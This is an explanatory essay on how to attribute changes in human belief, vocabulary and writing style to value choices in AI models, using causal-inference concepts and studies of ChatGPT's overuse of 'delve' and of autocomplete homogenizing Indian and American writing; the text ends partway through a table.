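# Attributing changes in belief and culture to the value choices built into AI models

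## What must be shown before a change in belief can be traced to a model's values

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. The company that trains a model also determines how it behaves where reasonable people would want different things, such as whether it takes a side on euthanasia or lists the positions, how firmly it corrects someone who is wrong about vaccines, and how formal its prose is. Each of these is a value choice, whether the company made it deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Most people encounter these choices as default behaviour, which is what the model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given it special instructions.

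*Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites OpenAI's count of more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. With so many users, it is natural to suspect that the companies' value choices affect what people believe and how they write. But attributing a change to a value choice is a fairly strong claim, because it means that the choice caused the change and that a different choice would have made the change smaller or prevented it.

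### Two claims about what chatbots are doing to people

*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes from *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, a March 2026 essay by Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex. In the quoted passages, Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the wider public and that LLMs, which he calls a "technocratising force", are moving it back. His main reason is commercial. AI companies compete to sell something like expert intelligence, and a product that gives out partisan or false material loses customers and invites lawsuits. According to a summary of the essay by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams thinks people will listen to chatbots because they can address a user's particular doubts, can keep answering questions, and don't condescend the way human experts sometimes do.

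Hvylya reports that Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and admits that it rests mostly on his own use of LLMs. He expects an effect "at the margin", and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more.

The other claim is that chatbots make people write and think alike. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes an opinion piece that makes this claim. Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology at the University of Southern California, wrote the piece with colleagues. They reviewed studies from several fields and concluded that LLMs tend to reproduce the outlook of people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. Daryani argues that when millions of people draft their messages with such systems, the differences between those people fade. This is homogenization, in which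 people or groups come to differ less in what they write, think or value.

The claims overlap more than their tone suggests, since Williams grants that pulling everyone towards expert opinion could reduce the variety of views. Williams argues from incentives and personal experience, and Daryani's group from other people's studies of models and users, but neither measured a change in a population's beliefs. Neither claim, as it stands, concerns a value choice. Williams describes the effect of LLMs as a class, compared with social media, and Daryani's group describes the effect of wide use of a few similar systems, compared with people writing for themselves.

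### The chain from a decision to a population

To get from a company's decision to a change in a society's beliefs, five things have to hold:

1. The value choice changes the model's outputs.
2. People meet those outputs in ordinary use.
3. Some of the people who meet them change what they think or how they write.
4. The change lasts, and it spreads to others.
5. A measure of the whole population moves.

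Evidence for one link between a model's values and a change in belief does not establish the next, but in public debate people often show one link and assume the rest. In March 2026 the journalist John Burn-Murdoch reported in the *Financial Times* that he had used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations, and that all of them nudged people away from extreme positions and towards expert-aligned ones. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis methodologically questionable. Even if the method was sound, the test was a simulation, so it provides evidence about the chatbots' side of a conversation but does not establish whether anyone's opinion changed.

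It does not quite establish the link from choice to outputs either. Outputs that lean towards experts could come from a developer's decision or from training text that all developers share. Roper raises a similar worry when he notes that LLMs also absorb the prejudices in their training data. To show that a decision was responsible, a researcher needs some idea of what the model would have produced if the developer had decided differently. Differences between chatbots are better evidence of this than similarities, but they are not conclusive, because rival models differ in many respects at once.

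Whether people encounter the outputs that a value choice affects depends a good deal on the choice. Pew found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, but Kotran's examples of such searches are drug interactions, holiday plans and engine warning lights. A company could change how its model discusses abortion and most of its users would never notice, whereas a change to the model's prose style would reach everyone who asks for help with an email. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a preprint from May 2026, predicts but does not show that most people will go on consuming little political news however widespread AI becomes, and that lasting, large-scale change in public opinion will remain difficult. A persuasive chatbot might therefore fail to change public opinion because too few people see what it says about politics.

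The last link can fail because a measure of belief can change when no belief has. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that "public opinion" refers both to people's beliefs and to their survey answers, and that AI can make it harder to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it. Similarly, if half a country starts using a chatbot to write business letters, the vocabulary of those letters changes at once, even if people's own vocabulary stays the same.

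It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a flat poll that a model has had no effect. If 20% of adults ask a model about some moral issue, the model's stance changes the minds of 5% of them, and half of those still hold the new view a year later, then 0.5% of all adults have durably changed their minds. These figures are made up, but they are not especially low. In a country of 200 million adults, 0.5% is a million people, yet a poll of 1,000 respondents, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, would almost certainly miss the change, so a flat result is weak evidence against an effect of this size.

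### What an effect is

Suppose a company trains its model to hedge on moral questions (policy A). When a user asks whether it is wrong to eat animals, the model lays out several positions and declines to choose. Under policy B, the same model answers directly. After a month of use, a researcher asks each user to rate how certain they are of their own view from 0 to 10.

For any one user, write Y(A) for the certainty they would report after a month with the hedging version and Y(B) for the certainty they would report after a month with the direct version. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The effect of the hedging policy on that user, relative to answering directly, is

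Y(A) − Y(B).

The user lives through the month only once. If they spent it with the hedging version, the researcher can record Y(A), but Y(B) remains a counterfactual, the outcome that would have occurred with the other version. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) names this the fundamental problem of causal inference and states that nobody can observe both values on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect.

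A researcher can sometimes compare two versions of a model by trying both on the same person, one after the other. Holland gives the example of a light switch. When we flick it and the light comes on, most of us feel we know what would have happened otherwise, because we assume that the room a second ago was the same in every way that matters. He contrasts this with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and can't then be taught the standard programme from the same starting point. Moral beliefs seem much more like the arithmetic case, because someone who has spent May getting direct answers about eating animals will still remember those answers in June.

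Researchers usually get around this problem by estimating the average effect across users rather than the effect on a single user. The example below uses four invented users and shows both potential outcomes for each, which no real researcher could observe.

| User | Y(A): hedging | Y(B): direct | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Carla | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Dev | 8 | 8 | 0 |
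| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 | −1 |

The average treatment effect is −1, so hedging leaves these people, on average, one point less certain than direct answers would have. A real researcher sees only one outcome per user, but can still estimate that average by assigning versions at random. There are six ways to give two of the four users the hedging version and the other two the direct one. Four of these splits yield a difference of −1, and the two lopsided ones yield −5 and +3, so the average over all six is again −1. With four users, an unlucky split could easily mislead the researcher, but with thousands, splits this lopsided become very rare. This is why researchers trust randomized experiments. The average still hides how the effect varies from person to person, since nobody in the table has an effect of −1.

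### Compared with what?

Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In the example so far, we compared hedging with the same model answering directly. People who argue about chatbots usually have a different alternative in mind, often without saying which, and the effect can change completely depending on the alternative. Ana's certainty after a month with the hedging model is 3. Suppose we also knew what it would have been in five other worlds.

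| What Ana uses instead | Her certainty | "Effect" of the hedging model | What differs besides the hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, answering directly | 5 | −2 | Nothing, if the developer changed nothing else |
| The company's previous model | 3 | 0 | Knowledge, fluency, tone, length of answers |
| A rival chatbot | 6 | −3 | Another company's data and all its other choices |
| A search engine | 4 | −1 | No conversation; Ana picks her own sources |
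| No AI at all | 2 | +1 | Everything a chatbot brings, and whatever she would have done with the time |

Every row is correct. A critic who says the hedging model made Ana less sure of herself and a defender who says it made her surer can both be right, because the critic is comparing it with a more direct model and the defender is comparing it with nothing. The lower rows are also vaguer than they look. Google now puts AI summaries in its search results, so a search engine is no longer an AI-free alternative, and "no AI at all" could mean talking to a moral philosopher or watching TikTok.

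Only comparing the hedging model with the same model answering directly isolates the effect of the value choice. The other comparisons are useful for other purposes. The last row, for example, would help someone decide whether schools should allow chatbots. But each of these comparisons involves other differences besides hedging, so its result cannot be attributed to hedging alone.

Comparing a model that hedges with one that answers directly takes some care. Experimenters have to choose which direct answer the second model gives, since telling Ana that eating animals is wrong makes for a different comparison than telling her it is fine. If the hedging model also writes longer answers, the length may explain any difference in what people come to believe. Experimenters can come close to a clean comparison by keeping the same model and changing only its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues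 (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, telling the same models to argue for a conspiracy theory with some participants and against it with others.

The online textbook chapter *Causes* gives a further requirement in Holland's words: causes are only things that "could, in principle, be treatments in an experiment". A loose claim such as "the model is too Western" does not meet this requirement, because it describes the model without specifying what anyone would do differently. The remedies that Daryani and her colleagues propose are more specific. They want developers to train on material from more languages and regions, to bring culturally diverse examples and outside experts into the later stages of training, and to have reviewers judge answers by more than one cultural standard. Each of these is a separate treatment with its own effect,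 and one could matter a great deal while the others hardly matter.

### Four things that spoil the comparison

A confounder influences both exposure to a model and the outcome, so it can be mistaken for an effect of the model. Philosophy students, for example, might use chatbots more than most people and also grow less certain about ethics during their degree. Heavy users would then be less certain on average than light users, even if the chatbots had no effect. Comparing the same population before and after a model's release has a different kind of confounder, because other things happen in the meantime. In Mounk's interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams says that AI is affecting the economy, education, culture and the information environment all at once, which makes it hard to be highly confident about its course.

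Self-selection occurs when users choose the chatbot, or the amount of use, that suits what they already believe. If the four users in the earlier example choose for themselves, Ana and Ben pick the hedging version because they are already unsure, and Carla and Dev pick the direct version because they prefer straight answers. The researcher then sees an average of 3.5 in the hedging group and 8.5 in the direct group, a difference of −5. That is five times the true average effect, and most of the difference existed before anyone used the chatbot.

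Spillovers are effects on people who never used the model, passed on through conversation, media or institutions. Suppose an experimenter gives Ana the hedging version and Carla the direct one, and the two friends discuss it over lunch. Carla picks up some of Ana's new doubt. The measured gap between them shrinks, although the hedging has now influenced two people. The notation above leaves this out, because writing Y(A) for a user means assuming that the outcome depends only on the version that user had.

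An equilibrium effect is the effect once everyone is exposed and people, media and institutions have adjusted to one another. It may be larger than the effect measured in a trial of a few thousand users, for example if teachers and newspapers also start hedging because everyone around them does. It may also be smaller, if people get tired of hedging and go elsewhere for firm opinions. Daryani's colleague Morteza Dehghani describes a loop in which model outputs enter our shared knowledge and then become training material for the next models. Such a loop exists only at the scale of a society, and once it is running, there may be no unaffected group left for comparison.

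### What a cause does, and what caused a change

So far the question has been what a given policy does to people on average. In public debate, people more often want to know why something has already changed. Holland distinguishes between the effects of causes and the causes of effects, and argues that statistics should concentrate on the effects of causes, where measurement is most useful.

An experiment showing that a model can change beliefs does not establish that the model caused a later change across a population. Suppose a large, well-run experiment finds that a month of hedged answers from a model lowers moral certainty by one point on average, and five years later a national survey finds that moral certainty has dropped by one point. The match is weak evidence that the model caused the drop. Perhaps only a tenth of the population ever asked the model a moral question. Churches, schools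 and the news also changed over those five years, and some of those changes may have raised certainty while others lowered it. If the survey had found no drop, the model might still have lowered certainty while an opposing trend hid its effect.

The same problem arises for a single person. Suppose a fifth user, Eva, became less certain over a month with the hedging model. The experiment gives an average of −1, but in the table above that average comes from two people who moved by two points and two who did not move at all, so we can't tell from it which kind of person Eva is. We would want to know the chance that her change would not have happened without the hedging, which statisticians call the probability of necessity. Estimating it takes stronger assumptions than estimating an average effect.

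### Why the comparison matters for judging developers

Anyone who praises or blames a developer for the results of its choices is making a claim about the difference those choices made, which can be much smaller than the effect of the technology. Suppose Williams is right that competition pushes every serious AI company towards expert opinion. Then chatbots as a whole might shift public opinion noticeably, but any one company that had chosen otherwise would have changed very little, because its users would have moved to a competitor. Conversely, if all the major models hedge on moral questions, comparing them will show no effect of hedging, even if it is large.

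The right remedy also depends on the cause. If people are losing their moral confidence because they have a chatbot to consult, a regulator who orders companies to make their models more direct will accomplish little. If the models' hedging caused the loss, that order might work, and restricting access to chatbots would be a needlessly drastic way to get the same result.

A company can be judged on more than its results. A developer that trained its model to deceive people would have done wrong even if nobody believed the model. But "our model leaves people better informed" and "your model is making everyone think alike" are both claims about results, and anyone who makes either claim should be ready to say what the model is being compared with.

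## The word "delve": from raters' preferences to everyday speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used certain formal English words far more often than people do, and "delve" became the most famous of them. GPT-3.5, the model that most ChatGPT users had for the first 18 months, often inserted the word when researchers asked it only to polish a scientific abstract. Whether people say "delve" or "explore" probably matters little, but researchers can use "delve" to trace a model's influence because a sudden rise in a rare word is easy to count. They have now followed the words that ChatGPT overused through most of the chain from a company's training decisions to the way people talk, although the evidence is weakest at the start of that chain.

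### Did raters teach models to say "delve"?

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human feedback. Raters pick which of two answers to the same request they prefer, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If raters slightly favour answers that contain certain words, a model could learn to overuse those words without anyone intending it.

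Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in two small models from Meta, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Instruct, of which only Instruct has had feedback training. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 to continue. Instruct used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as Base, and the verb "underscore" about 29 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

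So something Meta did between the two versions changed the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward argue that feedback training is the most plausible cause. But Meta also trained the Instruct model to follow instructions, use software tools and behave safely, and comparing the two models can't separate the effects of these steps.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters prefer such words. They had Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of nearly equal length, each with one version containing many of the words Instruct favours and one containing few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

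A preference this small could still matter, since training combines a very large number of comparisons. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The main significance test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for differences between participants and between pairs, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from the 50% expected by chance. By the same figures, the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and researchers usually want about two.

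Juzek and Ward also excluded nearly half of the participants, most for failing attention checks and some for answering too fast. This is normal in online studies and removes noise, but it may also have removed the people most like real raters, if real raters skim. Juzek and Ward themselves suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text might take certain words as a sign of quality.

The experiment didn't test "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing any of 21 notorious "AI words" after a backlash against "delve" had begun. For their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they recruited 201 people in India, and participants tended to dislike texts containing "delve". Something similar may have happened with "nuanced" in the new experiment, where versions containing it won only 46.6% of the time. People who have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style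 are poor substitutes for the raters who helped train it.

Llama is also made by a different company than ChatGPT, and the makers of the major models keep many details of their feedback training private. Outsiders therefore can't properly check whether raters' preferences led ChatGPT to favor "delve", though the hypothesis is reasonable and has some indirect support.

### From the model into scientific papers

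The evidence that ChatGPT's vocabulary reached print is much clearer. Researchers measure this through excess vocabulary, which is how much more common certain words have become than their earlier trend would predict. The first estimates were low. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites one count in which just over 1% of papers from 2023 contained telltale words such as "meticulously" and "intricate". Later studies of excess words put the share of LLM-assisted papers in 2024 at 12% to 16%.

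Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, explain why those figures were too low. Their simplest example is the word "these", which LLMs also overuse. In December 2025, 50% of the biomedical abstracts in their collection contained it, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap of 17 percentage points is a minimum for the share of abstracts written with an LLM's help, because it excludes LLM-assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

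To correct for this, let β be the share of abstracts written with an LLM's help, p the share of unassisted abstracts that contain the word, r the share of assisted abstracts that contain it, and q the share in the whole collection. Then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r directly, but it can't be more than 1. So β must be at least (q − p) / (1 − p), which for "these" is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues get a tighter estimate by counting papers that contain at least one word from a large group of such markers. Nearly every LLM-assisted paper should contain at least one, so r is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of LLM help in December 2025.

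Estimates for other fields depend heavily on the method. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) uses the older approach and estimates 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the newer approach to abstracts in Korean and estimates 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026.

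These numbers are good evidence that people publish text containing models' preferred words, but weak evidence that anyone's own vocabulary has changed. A biologist who pastes in a paragraph containing "delve" may never use the word herself. The estimates also assume that unassisted writing would have stayed on its 2018–2022 trend. If scientists have started to pick up ChatGPT's words, some of the 89% may have written their papers without AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing, which seems right, but a collection of papers can't settle the question.

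### Building a world without ChatGPT from other words

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted conversation, where no chatbot supplies the words. The much larger 2026 version of their study covers 737,083 hours of podcasts published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept only conversations that sounded spontaneous, using software they had trained on human judgements of hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. They also scored every word by how strongly GPT models favour it, which they measured by asking the models to polish human-written texts and comparing the results with the originals.

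"Delve" might have become more common even if ChatGPT had never existed. To estimate what would have happened in that case, Yakura and colleagues used synthetic control, a method that economists have used to compare California after a tobacco-control programme with a weighted mixture of other states. In this study, words take the place of states:

1. For every month, the researchers calculated the share of podcast episodes that contained "delve".
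2. They picked 100 "donor" words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They chose only words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid. They also left out the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start saying "delve" may say its synonyms less.
3. They weighted the donors so that the mixture matched the history of "delve" before the release as closely as possible. The result was 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with six other words making up the rest.
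4. They followed the same mixture after the release. Its frequency is the estimate of how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect.

The donors are useful because they tracked "delve" for about six years, long enough to make a coincidental match less likely. They don't need to have anything to do with delving. If the mixture predicted "delve" in 10 of every 1,000 episodes and it occurred in 14.4, the estimated effect would be 44%.

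Yakura and colleagues found that percentage for science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release. The estimates for other kinds of podcast, and for a later period, are less clear-cut. Each range in the table is a 95% confidence interval.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
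| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

A gap of 44% means little if the method often produces gaps that large by chance. The researchers therefore ran placebo tests, repeating the procedure for each of the 100 donor words as though ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. No donor departed from its own synthetic control as sharply as "delve" did, relative to how closely the word and its control had matched before the release. If "delve" were no different from the donors, it would rank first out of 101 about 1% of the time.

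They also took the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, assumed in turn that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and measured whether use of the words sped up afterwards. On average, the trend hardly changed. A clear acceleration appeared only once the 18 months after the assumed date included the real release, and it was largest for an assumed date of September 2023. The delay is plausible, since people need time to pick up a word, but it also means that the start of the change can be dated only roughly from these data.

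Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 word stems (a stem covers forms such as "delve", "delves" and "delving") and found that the result extends beyond "delve". Of the 36 stems that GPT models favoured most, 28 sped up after the release, 13 of them clearly, while 8 slowed down, 2 of them clearly. The yearly growth of these 36 rose by an average of about 7 percentage points relative to their synthetic controls. Larger groups, which included words the models favoured less, showed a smaller average rise. Words that GPT models avoid showed no matching decline.

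### A smaller study of the same podcasts before and after

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Twenty words that LLMs overuse became more common as a group, while a group of their synonyms hardly changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the estimate from the larger study, but the rise was not statistically significant. The word is so rare in conversation that the percentage is based on roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after.

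Because this study is so much smaller, its failure to find a significant rise in "delve" is only weak evidence against the larger one. But it has an advantage, because Anderson and colleagues took equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after. If more academics had started podcasts after 2022, formal words, which GPT models also tend to use, would have become more common across podcasts even if no speaker had changed. Synthetic control might not correct for this, because "arc" and "Mars" wouldn't necessarily become more common too. Comparing each podcast with itself removes much of the problem, although the guests may still have changed.

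The two studies' results differ for some words. Use of "crucial" fell by 25% in the smaller study but clearly sped up in the larger one. These results may be compatible, because a word can become less common and still be used more than its earlier trend predicted. Anderson and colleagues also counted episodes from 2025, when "delve", at least, was already going out of fashion. Still, the difference suggests that the result for any single word is weak evidence.

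Anderson and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They note that many of these words were becoming more common before ChatGPT, that "align" may have spread because people now talk about aligning AI with human values, and that their study has no counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues partly supply one. Neither group knows which speakers used ChatGPT, so a podcast host could have picked up "delve" directly from the chatbot, from papers and emails that other people wrote with it, or from a guest who had started using the word.

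### Swapping "cup" for "mug"

Yakura and colleagues also tested experimentally whether talking to a chatbot can change the words people use. They had 496 people play an online guessing game with a chatbot that described pictures. Each participant was randomly assigned a version of the chatbot instructed to use one of two everyday synonyms, such as "cup" or "mug". After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

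This experiment is close to the comparison needed for attribution, because the model stayed the same and only its word preferences differed. It shows that those preferences can change how people speak for at least a few minutes, but nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day. It was also an easy case, since participants already knew both words and lost nothing by switching. People copy each other's words in conversation to a similar degree, so a chatbot may be unusual mainly in how many people it talks to.

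### ChatGPT's release or OpenAI's training?

The podcast study estimates the effect of ChatGPT's release, so it compares a world with ChatGPT to a world without it. To attribute the change to a value choice, one would want to compare ChatGPT with an otherwise identical version that didn't overuse "delve".

The pattern across words supports part of the claim that raters' preferences changed everyday speech. People discussing a new technology use its vocabulary more, which could explain why "prompt" became more common in the podcasts, but not why "boast" or "meticulous" did. Since the increase is concentrated in the words that GPT models favour, the models' preferences probably caused it, and not just the existence of chatbots. But the podcasts would look the same whether those preferences came from the raters, the original training text or some other step. To connect them to a particular decision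 at OpenAI, we have to rely on the experiments with Llama.

The researchers were also lucky that, for about 18 months, most users talked to a single model with a very pronounced quirk. Editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of finding "delve" in a scientific abstract by about 380. For GPT-4o the multiple is about 40, and GPT-5 uses the word less than people do. People now use many models from several companies, so if a word that all of them overuse became more common, it would be hard to say whose model was responsible.

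The donor words are another weak point. If ChatGPT also changed how often people say "convey", the mixture no longer represents a world without ChatGPT. The estimated effect would be too small if the donors rose because of ChatGPT and too large if they fell. Yakura and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. They reply that the gap would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences, because it compares words the model favours with words it treats neutrally. That seems right, but the 44% is then a difference between kinds of words, which may not equal the full effect on "delve". The gap remained when they changed how they chose and weighted the donors, though the statistical evidence for it was weaker in some versions.

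### Why people stopped saying it

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By then people were publicly mocking the word as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have started to avoid it. In May 2024, OpenAI also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT, so users began to see the word less.

Mockery seems to explain at least part of the fall better than people seeing the word less often. GPT-4o still heavily overused "delve". Less exposure should also return people to their old habits, but the estimates for late 2025 and early 2026 are below the old level. Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" was already becoming rarer in biomedical abstracts in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. Other words that early models used heavily, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed common in podcasts, perhaps because fewer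 people recognise them as AI words. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, examined 1.25 million articles and found that some LLM-associated terms declined between 2024 and 2025 while others kept rising. Still, GPT-5 tends to remove "delve" from texts it edits, which may have helped push the word below its old level.

There is also some reason to doubt the later estimates. "Delve" fell furthest in sports podcasts and in the general sample, where it had never clearly risen. People who never picked up the word might avoid it too, but "arc" and "dose" may also be a poor guide to "delve" after three years. Yakura and colleagues limit their main analysis to the first 18 months.

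If the fall is real, ChatGPT's effect on the use of "delve" depends on when it is measured. After 15 months ChatGPT had made the word more common, and after three years it had made it rarer, partly because the public had noticed and reacted.

### Does a quirk count as a value choice?

Probably nobody at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should say "delve", but a value choice need not be deliberate, and people can reasonably want different vocabularies from a model. Juzek and Ward ask whose preferences a model should reflect, since words that appeal to raters may annoy users. The choice can also affect people who depend on these models. Yakura and colleagues note that chatbots help non-native speakers write formal English, but that words like "delve" may now make readers think less of those writers.

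So it makes sense to count "delve" as the result of a value choice, that of training on certain raters' preferences without correcting for their taste in words. It is still unclear what OpenAI should have done instead. It could have hired different raters, rebalanced their answers or penalised the word directly, but no one has compared how these options would affect users. The case became simpler once the overuse was publicly known, because OpenAI could then either keep it or remove it. Yakura and colleagues attribute its disappearance to OpenAI reacting, though it could also be a side effect of other changes in training.

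### Beliefs have no "delve"

Both research groups worry that beliefs could spread in the same way. Anderson and colleagues call the process "seep-in", meaning that repeated exposure makes a word or idea part of how a person speaks or thinks even though they never preferred it. The experiment with synonyms makes this worry a little more plausible, because hardly anyone noticed what was happening to them. But people have much more at stake in their moral and political views than in a word like "cup", because they have reasons for those views and often friends who share them.

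Even if beliefs do spread this way, they would be much harder to trace. "Delve" was rare before 2022, a single model suddenly used it often, and anyone can count it in a transcript. A belief such as "experts are usually right about vaccines" was common long before chatbots, and people also get it from doctors, schools and newspapers. Researchers would need surveys to measure it, and few surveys repeat the same question every month for six years. They would also struggle to find donors, meaning unaffected beliefs to compare it with. Thousands of words are unrelated to "delve", but trust in vaccines is related to trust in doctors, governments and the news, and a chatbot might affect all of them.

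The nearest equivalent to "delve" would be an unusual argument or factual mistake that one model keeps repeating and that almost nobody had made before. Researchers could search podcasts for it in the same way. That search wouldn't detect the influence of a model that hedges on euthanasia, because plenty of people were already hedging on it.

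## Writing assistants and the narrowing of style, ideas and cultural detail

Daryani and her colleagues expect people from different backgrounds to start describing their lives in the same way, a much broader concern than the spread of single words like "delve". Researchers have tested this mainly with writing assistants, programs that suggest the next few words or rewrite a draft on request. These programs put a model's choices straight into the user's text, so researchers can fairly easily show that the text has changed. Most studies don't test whether the writer has changed too, which is much harder to show.

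### Indian and American essays with the same autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, used the paid research site Prolific to recruit 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in the same country since birth. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 participants to see autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, and 53 to write without them. The suggestions were phrases of up to about ten words, shown in grey and added to the text only if the participant pressed the tab key.

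With suggestions, Indians and Americans wrote more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same subject rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less. The researchers then trained a program to guess whether an author was Indian or American. It correctly identified the author's country for 90.6% of the texts people wrote alone and 83.5% of those they wrote with suggestions. For emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, hardly better than the roughly 55% it would get by always guessing the larger group.

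The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their significance levels, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations even though they come from only 118 people. One person's unusual essay about sushi, for example, appears in about 30 pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted texts with the other country's unaided ones. With assistance, Indians' writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, while Americans' writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. But GPT-4o supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian assisted texts and 42% in the American ones, so some of the difference may come from how much suggested text people accepted rather than what the suggestions contained.

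The suggestions are better evidence of a Western tilt. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first public figure it suggested. They mostly kept typing until the suggestions fitted, so their choice of subject changed little. Sushi appeared in none of the 24 Indian food essays written without AI and in 3 of the 36 written with it. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without AI and 44% with it. With so few participants, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

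The way people described Indian things changed more visibly. One participant who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but otherwise focused on family gatherings, new clothes and gifts. A participant writing about biryani without suggestions described the Malabar style, with nutmeg in the recipe and date chutney on the side. One with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices", though that essay also names the Hyderabadi version. Agarwal and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations, so they don't show how often such detail disappears.

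### How to measure sameness

Researchers use at least four measures of homogenization, and they can disagree about the same texts.

Agarwal and colleagues' main measure is average pairwise similarity. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If A and B are the lists for two texts, their similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

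sim(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| |B|).

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, define an essay's homogenization as its average similarity to all the other essays on the same subject. They average this over all essays to score the whole collection. They measure similarity in two ways, one of which counts shared sequences of words.

Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text or collection divided by the total number of words. This measure is simple, but it falls as texts get longer, so it is only fair for comparing texts of similar length. Accuracy in guessing an author's group is interpreted in the opposite direction from the similarity score, because lower accuracy means the groups have become harder to tell apart. To study values, researchers can survey people and measure the spread of their answers, for example with the standard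 deviation.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose three people in one country and three in another each write an email to their boss, and we score every email for directness from 0 to 10. Then all six write again with the same writing assistant. The scores are invented.

| | First country | Second country | Average gap within a country | Average gap between countries | Authors a program could place |
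|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1.33 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With the assistant | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 1.33 | 2 | 5 of 6 |

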